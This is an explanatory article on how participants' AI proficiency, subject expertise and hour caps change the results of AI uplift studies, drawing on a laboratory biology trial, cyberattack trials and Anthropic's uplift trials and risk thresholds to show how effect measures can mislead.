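# How participants' AI skills, training and time limits affect AI uplift studies

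## What an uplift study estimates, and for whom

An AI uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give the AI to some volunteers but not others, set them all the same task and compare the results. Some studies concern ordinary work such as programming or customer service. Others concern dangerous uses. AI developers and governments want to know whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the answer can influence whether the developer releases the model and which safeguards it adds.

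An uplift study's result depends a good deal on how well the participants use AI tools, what they already know about the subject, how hard they try and how many hours the organisers give them. Two careful studies of the same model can therefore produce quite different numbers.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 rules for designing such experiments, lists conflicting definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute uses the word to mean help to bad actors with real harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. The plainest and safest definition of uplift is the change that access to an AI system makes to people's performance, compared with stated alternative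 resources. This change can be zero or negative.

### Two arms and an outcome

An uplift study is usually a randomised controlled trial with two groups. The treatment arm has the AI system, and the control arm has only the alternative, usually the internet without AI. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review written for physicians, explains that random assignment makes the comparison fair because participants do not choose their arm, so keen or clever people end up concentrated in one arm only by chance.

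For example, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices, people with little knowledge or practical skill in the field of the task. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five laboratory tasks that together model a virology workflow, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The 77 people in the treatment arm could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 76 in the control arm could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked on the device and on the network. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

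Uplift is always measured relative to what the control arm had, and it is difficult to keep AI out of that arm. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) point out that search engines now have AI built in, and that control participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial cannot get the trial drug on their own. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants reported occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

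The choice of outcome matters about as much. Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of three core tasks as their main outcome, which only 4 of 77 participants with AI and 5 of 76 without it achieved. But when the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the share of participants who completed the step was higher in the AI arm for 21 of them. The AI appears to have had no effect if you look only at the main outcome, but to have helped a little almost everywhere if you look only at the steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore argues for measuring progress at several key points along a task instead of relying on a single pass-or-fail result.

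### Stating the size of the effect

There are three common ways to compare the two arms' success rates. In the cell culture task from the same trial, for example, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, and 68.8% succeeded with AI, compared with 55.3% without it.

The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, or 68.8 − 55.3 = 13.5 percentage points. (The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often a death.) The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, 68.8 / 55.3, or about 1.24, so success was about a quarter more common with AI. The odds ratio does the same division with odds, which are successes per failure. The odds were 68.8 / 31.2, or 2.2, with AI and 55.3 / 44.7, or 1.24, without it, so the odds ratio is about 1.8.

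All three are correct, but 1.8 sounds much more impressive than 1.25. The two ratios are closer when success is rare. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives a rough threshold of 10%, below which the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio well. At higher rates the odds ratio can badly exaggerate the effect, especially when it is far from 1. For example, survival of 85% against 70% gives an odds ratio of 2.4 but a risk ratio of 1.2. Researchers often confuse the two. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a review of obstetrics and gynaecology research in which 26% of the studies misread odds ratios as risk ratios, and a review of obesity research that found a similar share.

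It has a counterpart in the uplift literature. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had novices answer hard biology questions at a computer, and their headline is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The interval they attach to that figure is an odds-ratio interval. Their adjusted accuracies rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is a factor of about 3.4. A reader who took the headline literally would expect 5% to become 21%. (The effect is large on any measure, so nothing much hangs on it in this case.)

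| Comparison | With AI | Without AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture, Hong and colleagues | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Three core tasks, Hong and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Biology questions, Zhang and colleagues | just over 17% | about 5% | about +12 points | about 3.4 | 4.16 |

Medical statisticians have long advised researchers to report both the difference between two rates and the risk ratio, as *Outcome measures reported in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* notes, because the ratio looks large when both rates are low. The difference is usually more useful for judging danger. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% and a rise from 5% to 15% are both threefold, but among a thousand people who try, the first means two more successes and the second means a hundred more.

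Each of these figures is also uncertain. For the three core tasks, the risk ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

### Uplift as a function of the people

A little notation makes the rest easier to follow. Let p stand for AI proficiency, the skill of getting good results from AI tools. Let e stand for subject expertise, and h for the hours a person has. Then

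U(p, e, h) = (success rate with AI) − (success rate without AI)

for people with those values of p, e and h. The three do not enter in the same way. Expertise and hours affect both success rates, since someone who knows biology, or has another month, will do better with or without a chatbot. More of either can therefore raise U or lower it, depending on which rate moves faster. AI proficiency matters almost entirely through the rate with AI, because people in the control arm have no AI to be proficient with.

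U is also defined for a given model, task and set of control-arm resources. Models change, so each value of U applies to a particular date. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the laboratory trial, and the treatment arm got access to both partway through. RAND's researchers found mostly insignificant uplift in a cyberattack trial that used models from 2025. The follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, concluded that AI as of April 2026 made offensive capability much more widely available than those earlier models had.

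Researchers publish an average of U over their own participants, at their own hour cap (the most time a participant may spend on the task). In the laboratory trial, the average is over 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with a cap of 156 hours. The target population, meaning the people a decision is about, may be quite different from the participants.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that AI adds 2 points to the success rate of low-proficiency users and 20 points to that of high-proficiency users, with expertise and hours the same for everyone. A study recruits a sample in which 70% are low-proficiency. Its average uplift is

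0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 points.

Now suppose that in the target population the proportions run the other way, with 70% high-proficiency:

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 14.6 points.

The researchers randomised properly, nobody cheated, and their published figure of 7.4 is correct for the people they studied. But the true figure for the target population is about twice that. Recruiting ten thousand more people with the same mix of participants would only make the estimate of 7.4 more precise.

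Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, give the general form of this calculation. They show that the average effect in the trial sample differs from the average effect in the target population when a characteristic that changes the size of the effect is more common in one group than in the other. In the example, the average effect is 2 + 18s points, where s is the share of high-proficiency users. If s is unknown for the target population, analysts can use a plausible range. With s between 50% and 90%, the uplift is between 11 and 18.2 points.

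Reweighting works only if the people in the trial cover the range of proficiency found in the target population, a condition that matters a great deal for misuse studies. If nobody in the sample is highly proficient, the data contain no estimate of the 20, and reweighting can't produce one.

Whether a characteristic changes the effect also depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. If AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15% and experts' from 40% to 60%, experts gain more in percentage points (20 against 10), but novices gain more as a ratio (3 against 1.5). *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the general rule that if both the treatment and the characteristic influence the outcome, the effect will vary with the characteristic on at least one of the two scales. A claim that AI helps novices more than experts is therefore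 incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

### What people mean by "confound"

People often say that AI proficiency "confounds" uplift studies. They may mean any of three things, which call for different remedies.

In the 7.4-point example, AI proficiency is an effect modifier, a factor that makes the effect larger or smaller. It can do this even when the two arms are equally proficient, so randomisation does not remove it. Randomisation spreads proficient people evenly between the arms but does not change how many of them are in the study.

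Strictly, a confounder is a factor that differs between the arms and also affects the outcome, so that readers mistake its effect for the AI's. Randomisation protects against this, but imperfectly in a small study. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*, following Nancy Cartwright and Angus Deaton, notes that randomisation guarantees balance only on average over many trials, so any one trial can be unbalanced. If 12 of 40 participants are highly proficient, an even split puts six of them in each arm of 20. A random draw will put eight or more in the treatment arm about 15% of the time, and with eight the expected result is 9.2 points instead of the correct 7.4. An imbalance that lowers the result by as much is equally likely.

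The design of a study can also create differences between the arms. Participants in the laboratory trial chose a morning or an afternoon session, and people who prefer mornings may differ from people who prefer afternoons. The researchers randomised separately within each session, so a participant's choice of session could not be linked to their arm. Zhang and colleagues had ten of their participants alternate between AI and no AI from task to task. Each of the ten served as their own comparison, so their backgrounds could not differ between the two conditions. The other 47 participants in that study, who had science or engineering backgrounds, worked in one condition only.

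Dropouts can also unbalance the groups after random assignment. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. If the analysis counts them as failures, the cell culture result is the 68.8% against 55.3% given above, just short of conventional significance (P = 0.059). Among those who stayed, it is 79.7% against 62.5%, which is significant (P = 0.025). It is reassuring that 64 people remained in each arm, though this does not guarantee that the same sorts of people left both. The full-group result is safer because it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned.

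Finally, the factor may be part of the treatment. "AI access" might mean a chatbot alone, a chatbot plus a course in using it, or several models and a helpful colleague. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes the same point about breastfeeding. Some mothers who start will stop within weeks while others continue for months, and some supplement while others don't, so "the effect of starting" has no definite value until someone specifies the version.

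Suppose, in the invented example, that a course turns low-proficiency users into high-proficiency ones. If researchers give one arm both the AI and the course, and the other arm neither, they will find a gain of 20 points. This is the combined effect of the AI and the course, and it would be wrong to report it as the effect of AI access for people without the course, who gain 2 points. If the course also teaches some biology, part of the gain would have appeared without any AI, so the course is also a confounder.

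Hong and colleagues dealt with this by giving all participants the same four-hour introduction to AI tools before randomization, so both arms received whatever it taught about biology or studying in general. Their description of the treatment arm is a little confusing because it lists "LLM training" (training in the use of large language models) as though only that arm had received it. The comparison between the arms measures what AI access adds for people who have had four hours of training, not the effect of the training itself.

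### Two questions, one number

People who read an uplift study tend to want to know either how much the AI helps people as they use it now, or how much it could help a capable adversary once people have learned to use it well. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) complained that the field often confuses these questions, and that people in safety work usually care about the second.

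The answer to the question about present use is the average of U over today's users, with their present habits and the time they would really spend. The answer to the question about the adversary is U at particular values of p, e and h that may be rare today. With the invented numbers, uplift is 7.4 points for a population like the sample and 20 points for an adversary who has mastered the tools. A developer that had decided to tolerate up to 10 points would therefore release the model if it used the first figure, but not if it used the second.

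Medicine has a similar division. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for mental health researchers, distinguishes trials that test whether a treatment works under optimised conditions from pragmatic trials, which test how well it works in something close to routine care. An uplift study with student volunteers and a half-day course is closer to a pragmatic trial, at least in terms of AI proficiency. Hong and colleagues write that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve, and they warn against using it to estimate worst-case risk.

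Some direct evidence shows that the two answers differ. On one of the molecular biology tests that Zhang and colleagues used, novices with AI scored 0.253 on average, while the best model working alone scored 0.492, so the participants got only part of the help the model could have given. On one set of short questions, however, the novices with AI beat the best model, so the gap depends on the task.

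A more capable adversary may not always get more uplift, because AI proficiency and subject expertise can have opposite effects. Someone who is better at using the AI should gain more from it, but someone who already knows the field may gain less because they could have done much of the work anyway. In RAND's cyberattack trial (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*), AI added 18 points for novices on the easiest challenge and 5 for technical participants, though the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. A skilled attacker with AI may still be more dangerous than a novice with AI, since U measures only what the AI adds, and an adversary's total chance of success also includes what they could do without it.

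## How hour caps and study length change the result

An uplift figure is meaningful only for a given time limit. If participants had ten minutes to do a hard task, nobody in either arm would finish and uplift would be zero, but if they had ten years, most of the people who could ever finish would have done so with or without AI, and uplift might again be close to zero. AI makes more difference at time limits between these extremes, so the hour cap the organisers choose affects how much uplift they measure.

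### The same AI at five different caps

Suppose that people without AI succeed at a constant rate of 0.01 an hour, so that in any given hour about one in a hundred of those still working will succeed. AI doubles the rate to 0.02. After h hours, the share of people who have succeeded is

1 − e^(−0.01h) without AI, and

1 − e^(−0.02h) with AI,

where e is the constant 2.718.

| Hour cap | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
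|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 4.6 points | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 18.1% | 33.0% | 14.8 points | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| 69 | 49.8% | 74.8% | 25.0 points | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 156 | 79.0% | 95.6% | 16.6 points | 1.21 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 95.0% | 99.8% | 4.7 points | 1.05 | 21 |

The AI doubles the rate in every row, so it is equally helpful throughout. But the risk difference rises to 25 points and then falls, the risk ratio shrinks steadily, and the odds ratio grows. Three teams could study this AI with caps of 5, 69 and 156 hours and correctly report gains of about 5, 25 and 17 points.

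Let x be the share of people who would still be unsuccessful without AI. Because AI doubles the rate, the share still unsuccessful with AI is x². The risk difference is x − x², which is largest when x is one half, at 69 hours. The risk ratio is (1 − x²)/(1 − x), which simplifies to 1 + x, so it falls from 2 towards 1 as x falls towards 0. The odds ratio is 1 + 1/x, which rises without limit as x falls.

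The speed-up does not depend on the cap in this example. Half the people succeed by hour 69 without AI and by hour 35 with it, and AI also halves the time it takes any other share of people to succeed. Researchers can estimate the speed-up if they record when each participant succeeds as well as whether they do.

Small studies are most likely to miss an effect at the two ends of the table. If AI makes people twice as fast and each arm has 20 people, the expected result with a 5-hour cap is one success without AI and two with it. This is a floor effect, in which the cap is so short, or the task so hard, that too few people succeed in either arm for a difference to show. At 300 hours, the expected result is 19 successes without AI and 20 with it. This is a ceiling effect, in which nearly everyone succeeds in both arms. At 69 hours, the expected result is 10 successes without AI and 15 with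 it, so the arms differ by five people instead of one.

### Where the constant rate breaks down

Novices learn the subject as they go, so real success rates tend to climb in both arms rather than stay constant. People with AI must also learn the tool, which can take many hours if the toolkit is large. Suppose they spend their first ten hours learning and only then start to succeed at a rate of 0.02 an hour, while the control arm succeeds at 0.01 an hour from the start. The AI arm will be behind until hour 20, and any study with a shorter cap will find that AI makes people worse.

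Fatigue lowers the rate, most obviously late in a long sitting. The rate for the whole group can also fall when nobody is tired, because the quickest people succeed first and only slower ones remain. If some participants would never succeed however long they had, the curve levels off below 100%.

Tasks with steps that people must do in order depart furthest from the simple model. Suppose a task has three steps, and people complete each one at a rate of 0.03 an hour without AI and 0.06 with it. The task still takes 100 hours on average without AI and 50 with it, but the results at each hour cap are quite different from those in the one-step example.

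| Hour cap | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.36% | 0.3 points | about 7 |
| 69 | 34% | 78% | 44 points | 2.3 |
| 156 | 85% | 99.5% | 15 points | 1.2 |

At very short caps the risk ratio approaches 8, which is the doubling cubed (2 × 2 × 2). Hardly any study could detect this, because even with 100 people in each arm the organisers should expect no successes after five hours. By 69 hours the difference is much larger than in the one-step case. The choice of cap therefore matters more for long, multi-step tasks, which are also the tasks that worry misuse researchers.

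### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues describe their trial with 153 novices as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On average, participants attended 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, or about 148 hours.

The organisers barred participants from studying the tasks between sessions, and participants could use the study's internet or AI access only during study hours. The ban makes the comparison cleaner because nobody can put in extra hours at home. But it also rules out reading in the evenings, which a determined person would do.

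Participants had to divide the 156 hours among five tasks, and the tasks did not all open at once, so several had effective time limits shorter than the overall cap. Accurate pipetting came first. Virus production, which used a harmless virus, opened only to people who had succeeded at cell culture, so anyone slow at cell culture had less time for virus production. The organisers released RNA quantification at session 23, which left at most 17 sessions, or 68 hours, even for someone who stopped working on the other tasks.

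The organisers gave very little help. They stated each task as an objective, without a protocol, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Participants could try each task as many times as they liked. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals of that kind can't explain a low result.

Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour AI course that covered good practice and prompt writing without favouring any company's product. Participants worked at their own pace through exercises on images, documents and handling made-up answers. The scenarios were generic and only loosely related to biology, and the course contained no examples from the study. Four hours is under 3% of the time participants then had in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies train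 people more thoroughly and more often.

Only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. When the researchers planned the study, they had assumed 40.4% and 18.8%. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated the rates, predicting 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The low success rates left the trial with little statistical power. Based on the success rate observed in the control arm, the researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The main result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect in these conditions, but poor evidence that there was no effect.

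A long study that records only final results can miss most of AI's benefit, and pipetting is an example. Participants with AI typically succeeded after about two days and five attempts, compared with three days and eight attempts for the control arm. By the end, about 82% had succeeded with AI and 78% without it. The final gap was small because the control arm had eight weeks to learn a skill that most people could pick up in days.

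AI made the clearest difference in cell culture, a task that was neither so hard that almost everyone failed nor so easy that almost everyone succeeded. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it. Half the treatment arm had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control arm. The average time to success was about six days shorter with AI (P = 0.02), counting people who had not succeeded by the end as taking the whole study period.

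Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI makes success on a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

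These figures are more informative than the main result, but the researchers chose the analysis after the fact, and the hour cap affects it too. Because 78% of the control arm succeeded at pipetting, the ratio could have been only 1.29 even if every AI user had succeeded. In a shorter trial, where most people still found pipetting difficult, the same AI could have produced a higher pooled ratio.

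### How much the participants used the AI

People in the treatment arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual totals over the study ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). About 40% never uploaded an image, though participants had smartphones and much of the work involved judging by eye whether cells looked healthy. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could not export images sent to Claude.

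Participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed. The researchers could test this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at most of the other tasks. Participants whose use was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of success (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Those who uploaded one standard deviation more images had 0.95 times the odds (0.59 to 1.52).

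Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of use and the benefit, and suggest that effective use may require more prompting skill than their participants had. They may well be right, but the usage data are weak support for this. The interval for tokens is wide enough to include a large benefit from heavier use. The amount of use was also not randomised, so the heaviest users may have been the most motivated participants or the ones struggling most. If they were the ones struggling most, their failures would hide any benefit from the extra questions they asked.

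Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The two arms reported similar levels of frustration and effort throughout, so the treatment arm's disappointment probably wasn't just a response to a hard task. A one-day study would have recorded that arm's early enthusiasm but not its decline.

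### What a longer trial might have shown

It is tempting to suppose that a longer trial would have found more uplift. For cell culture, it would probably have found less. The constant-rate model fits this task surprisingly well, given that participants had to take the cells through three rounds of growth in sequence. If you take only the final success rates and assume constant rates over the 53 days, half the treatment arm should have succeeded by about day 32 and half the control arm by about day 46. The actual figures were 31 and 45. (In the control arm this is hardly a test, since a final rate of 55% forces the halfway point to fall near the end.)

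On that assumption, AI made people about 1.45 times as fast, and the difference between the arms would peak around day 55, almost exactly when the trial stopped. A trial twice as long would have ended with about 90% success in the treatment arm and 80% in the control arm. The difference would have shrunk from 13.5 percentage points to 10, and the ratio from 1.25 to 1.13.

The three core tasks are different because so few people had finished them. More time would have raised the number of successes in both arms, but perhaps not enough to detect an effect of AI. If AI made people 1.4 times as fast at these tasks and rates stayed constant, the expected result after sixteen weeks would be about 13 successes with AI and 10 without it, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Success rates may well have been rising, since people were still learning and some had only the last steps to go, so this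 calculation could be too pessimistic. But it also assumes that participants keep trying after repeated failures. Still, a trial with a base rate this low needs more people or easier tasks, as well as more weeks.

A longer trial would also have tested a less stable treatment. New models arrived in the last weeks of this trial, and a year-long trial would average the effects of several generations of AI.

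The best evidence that more time would have favoured the treatment arm is its partial progress. The treatment arm led at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has usually passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through the rest of the task. The researchers' analysis by task is a better guide. For each of the four tasks with tracked steps, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

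Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to succeed eventually. This is reasonable, because nobody can finish a sequence without going through its middle steps, but the trial also contains a good example of how the argument can fail. For each task, the organisers set a milestone short of the finish, and the number of people who reached each point was as follows.

| Task | Reached milestone, without AI | Reached milestone, with AI | Finished, without AI | Finished, with AI |
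|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 of 76 | 58 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 of 76 | 22 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 12 of 77 |
| RNA quantification | 7 of 76 | 14 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 8 of 77 |

In molecular cloning, more people reached the milestone with AI, but fewer finished. Of those who got as far as the milestone, 14 of 18 finished without AI and only 12 of 22 with it. In RNA quantification, AI doubled the number at the milestone but added only three people at the finish. Cell culture is the one task of the three in which the lead held up. (For virus production the milestone was not a necessary stage on the way to the finish, so the same comparison isn't possible. There, 14 people finished with AI and 9 without.)

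The numbers are small, and chance could account for the reversal in cloning. But there are two good reasons to expect an early lead to disappear sometimes. First, the AI may be better at the early steps than the late ones. In cloning, participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the control arm, because the models often got the DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Second, selection could shrink the lead. If AI helps weaker participants get past the early steps, the people who reach the middle of the task with AI will be weaker on average than those who got there alone, and a smaller share of them will finish. Partial progress therefore makes later success more likely, but the control arm's success rate from that point shouldn't be used to estimate how many participants with AI will go on to succeed.

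### Anthropic's trials of two to four days

Anthropic has run much shorter trials, in which participants write plans and do no laboratory work. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a document on the model's capabilities and safety, describes a trial in which novices had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. The control group had basic internet resources, which Anthropic called the right comparison in a separate post because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants could use any software tools, but the organisers gave them no guidance on using them. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

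The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports these as uplift of 1.70 and 2.53 times. It had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out serious help to novices and released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic also cautioned that written plans are a weak proxy for real attacks, which also depend on hands-on skill, materials and persistence.

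In a later series of trials, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic reports an average score of 0.668 with that model, against 0.498 in an earlier trial with Opus 4. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The control group also did better with four days than with two, so Anthropic compared each model with the control group from its own trial. The average score was 1.97 times the control group's with Opus 4.5 and 1.82 times with Opus 4. Neither ratio met the threshold Anthropic had set in advance, which was more than 2.

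In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 0.52 for participants who had three days. It gives 0.61 for Opus 4.5, not the 0.668 in that model's own card. Opus 4.6's score is lower than both figures, more likely because its groups had a day less or because different people took part than because the model was less helpful. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's automated tests of creative biology and was the first Claude model to pass the lower thresholds on all six of its computational biology tasks. However, the published scores are not enough to separate the effects of time and participants from the effect of the model.

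Anthropic also counts critical failures, mistakes that would each probably ruin a protocol, so fewer failures mean a more dangerous result. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.8 out of a possible 18, and Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. By then Anthropic was using a stricter test for danger, and could rule out the capability if the average stayed above 1.8.

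Anthropic ran the virology trial again for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), along with a second uplift trial on a catastrophic biology scenario. *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures and notes that nobody produced a complete protocol. If the scoring hadn't changed, 4.3 would have triggered the warning in the Opus 4.5 card, but it is well above 1.8. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing, says the company has continued to test later models with people as well as with automated tests.

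These cards give readers little information for comparing the trials. Anthropic states the time limits in days, but participants may work very different numbers of hours in a day. Anthropic's written account of the Opus 4.5 trial omits the number of participants and any training they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses the Claude 4 trial as an example of a valuable test that may be less useful if outsiders cannot examine the method.

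### Why a fixed ratio means different things at different caps

In the constant-rate example, AI always makes people twice as fast, but the risk ratio falls as the cap grows. If a developer treats any ratio above 1.6 as dangerous, it will judge this AI dangerous after a trial of less than 51 hours and acceptable after a longer one.

Average scores behave in a similar way because they cannot go above 100%. If the control group scores c, the largest possible ratio is 1/c.

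| Trial | Time allowed | Control score | Score with AI | Ratio | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plan, Opus 4 | up to 2 days | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 4.0 |
| Virology protocol, Opus 4 | 2 days | about 27% | 50% | 1.82 | 3.7 |
| Virology protocol, Opus 4.5 | 4 days | about 34% | 67% | 1.97 | 2.9 |

(The control scores for the virology trials follow from dividing each score by its ratio.)

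Anthropic associated an uplift ratio of 5 with significant additional risk. In the acquisition trial, the control group scored 25%, so no model could have reached that ratio, which would have required an average score of 125%. Anthropic also gave an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because it would have required a score of 105%.

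A score of 70% would have reached the lower threshold of 2.8. But if the organisers had allowed a week, and the control group had used the extra days to reach 36%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio just under 2.8, and every model would have counted as an acceptable risk. Giving participants more time makes it easier for a developer to stay below a fixed ratio, even though a real attacker with more time is more dangerous.

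The virology trials show the same effect in real data. The ratio rose only slightly between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, from 1.82 to 1.97, while the gain in points rose from about 22 to about 33, which looks like a much larger change. The Opus 4.5 group would have reached the threshold of 2 with a score of 68%, about one point higher than it got. If Anthropic had reused the two-day control group, the ratio would have been 2.4, but that comparison would have been unfair because the group with AI had two more days. These figures don't show what the ratio would have been if both groups had stopped after two days.

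Very short caps cause the opposite problem, because very low scores can still produce a high ratio. If the control group scores 2% and the group with AI scores 6%, the ratio is 3, which is above Anthropic's acceptable level of 2.8, even though both groups have produced almost nothing useful. With 8 to 10 people in a group, one good plan in the control group could halve the ratio.

A ratio threshold therefore needs to come with an hour cap and an expected control score. A threshold of 2.8 means the average AI-assisted plan is 70% right if the control score is 25%, but only 28% right if the control score is 10%, and few people would worry equally about both.

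## How participants' skill with AI tools changes the result

Even with a well-chosen time limit, participants' skill with AI tools can determine whether a capable model produces a large uplift, no uplift or a loss.

### What the skill consists of

AI proficiency is really several abilities, and people can be good at some of them and poor at others.

One skill is knowing what the tool can do. Someone who doesn't know that a model can search the web or run code will do those parts of the task unaided and score like the control arm on them. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, one novice complained that the models had no internet access, although the toolkit included Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. Overestimating the tool's abilities also hurts performance. Another novice found the models good at explaining concepts but poor at calculation, and a more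 trusting person would have submitted the wrong numbers.

How participants word their questions matters because vague questions tend to get generic answers. One of the same novices got only general approaches from a model until they asked for exact specifications. Leading questions are worse, especially for people who trust the reply, because they may only be getting their own guess back. In a large medical trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) found that several participants asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress.

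The model also needs the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of their transcripts closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those. A trusting user makes this worse by treating a confident answer based on incomplete facts as if it covered the whole case. But more detail doesn't always help. In two transcripts, the model's first suggestions were right, and it added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

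People must then notice when an answer is wrong, which they are bad at. When Zhang and colleagues' participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. Confidence was therefore slightly more reliable with AI. But people with AI reported confidence of 90% or more much more often, so they had more chances to be confidently wrong.

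Deciding when to rely on the AI is a separate skill, and a little arithmetic shows when trust helps. Let a be the share of questions the AI gets right, and s the share the person would get right without it. If the person adopts the AI's answer on a fraction f of the questions, with no idea which answers are good, their expected score is

f × a + (1 − f) × s.

Suppose the AI alone scores 60% on a task and a person without it scores 20%. Given access to the AI, someone who always copies its answers scores 60%, someone who copies half the time scores 40%, and someone who ignores it scores 20%, so distrust alone could reduce uplift from 40 points to zero. But on a task where the AI scores 10% and the person scores 30%, always copying lowers the person's score by 20 points.

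Judging which AI answers to accept also raises scores, by an amount that depends on the task. Suppose a careful user adopts 90% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and otherwise uses their own answer. If the AI is right 60% of the time and the person alone is right 20% of the time, the careful user scores about 61%, compared with 60% for copying everything. If both are right 30% of the time, the careful user scores about 43%, a gain of 13 points over copying. (This assumes that the person's own success on a question is unrelated to the AI's.) Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference to the models was associated with better scores, which is unsurprising because their participants were novices and the models were usually far stronger on the questions. The same deference could lower scores substantially on a task that the models handle badly.

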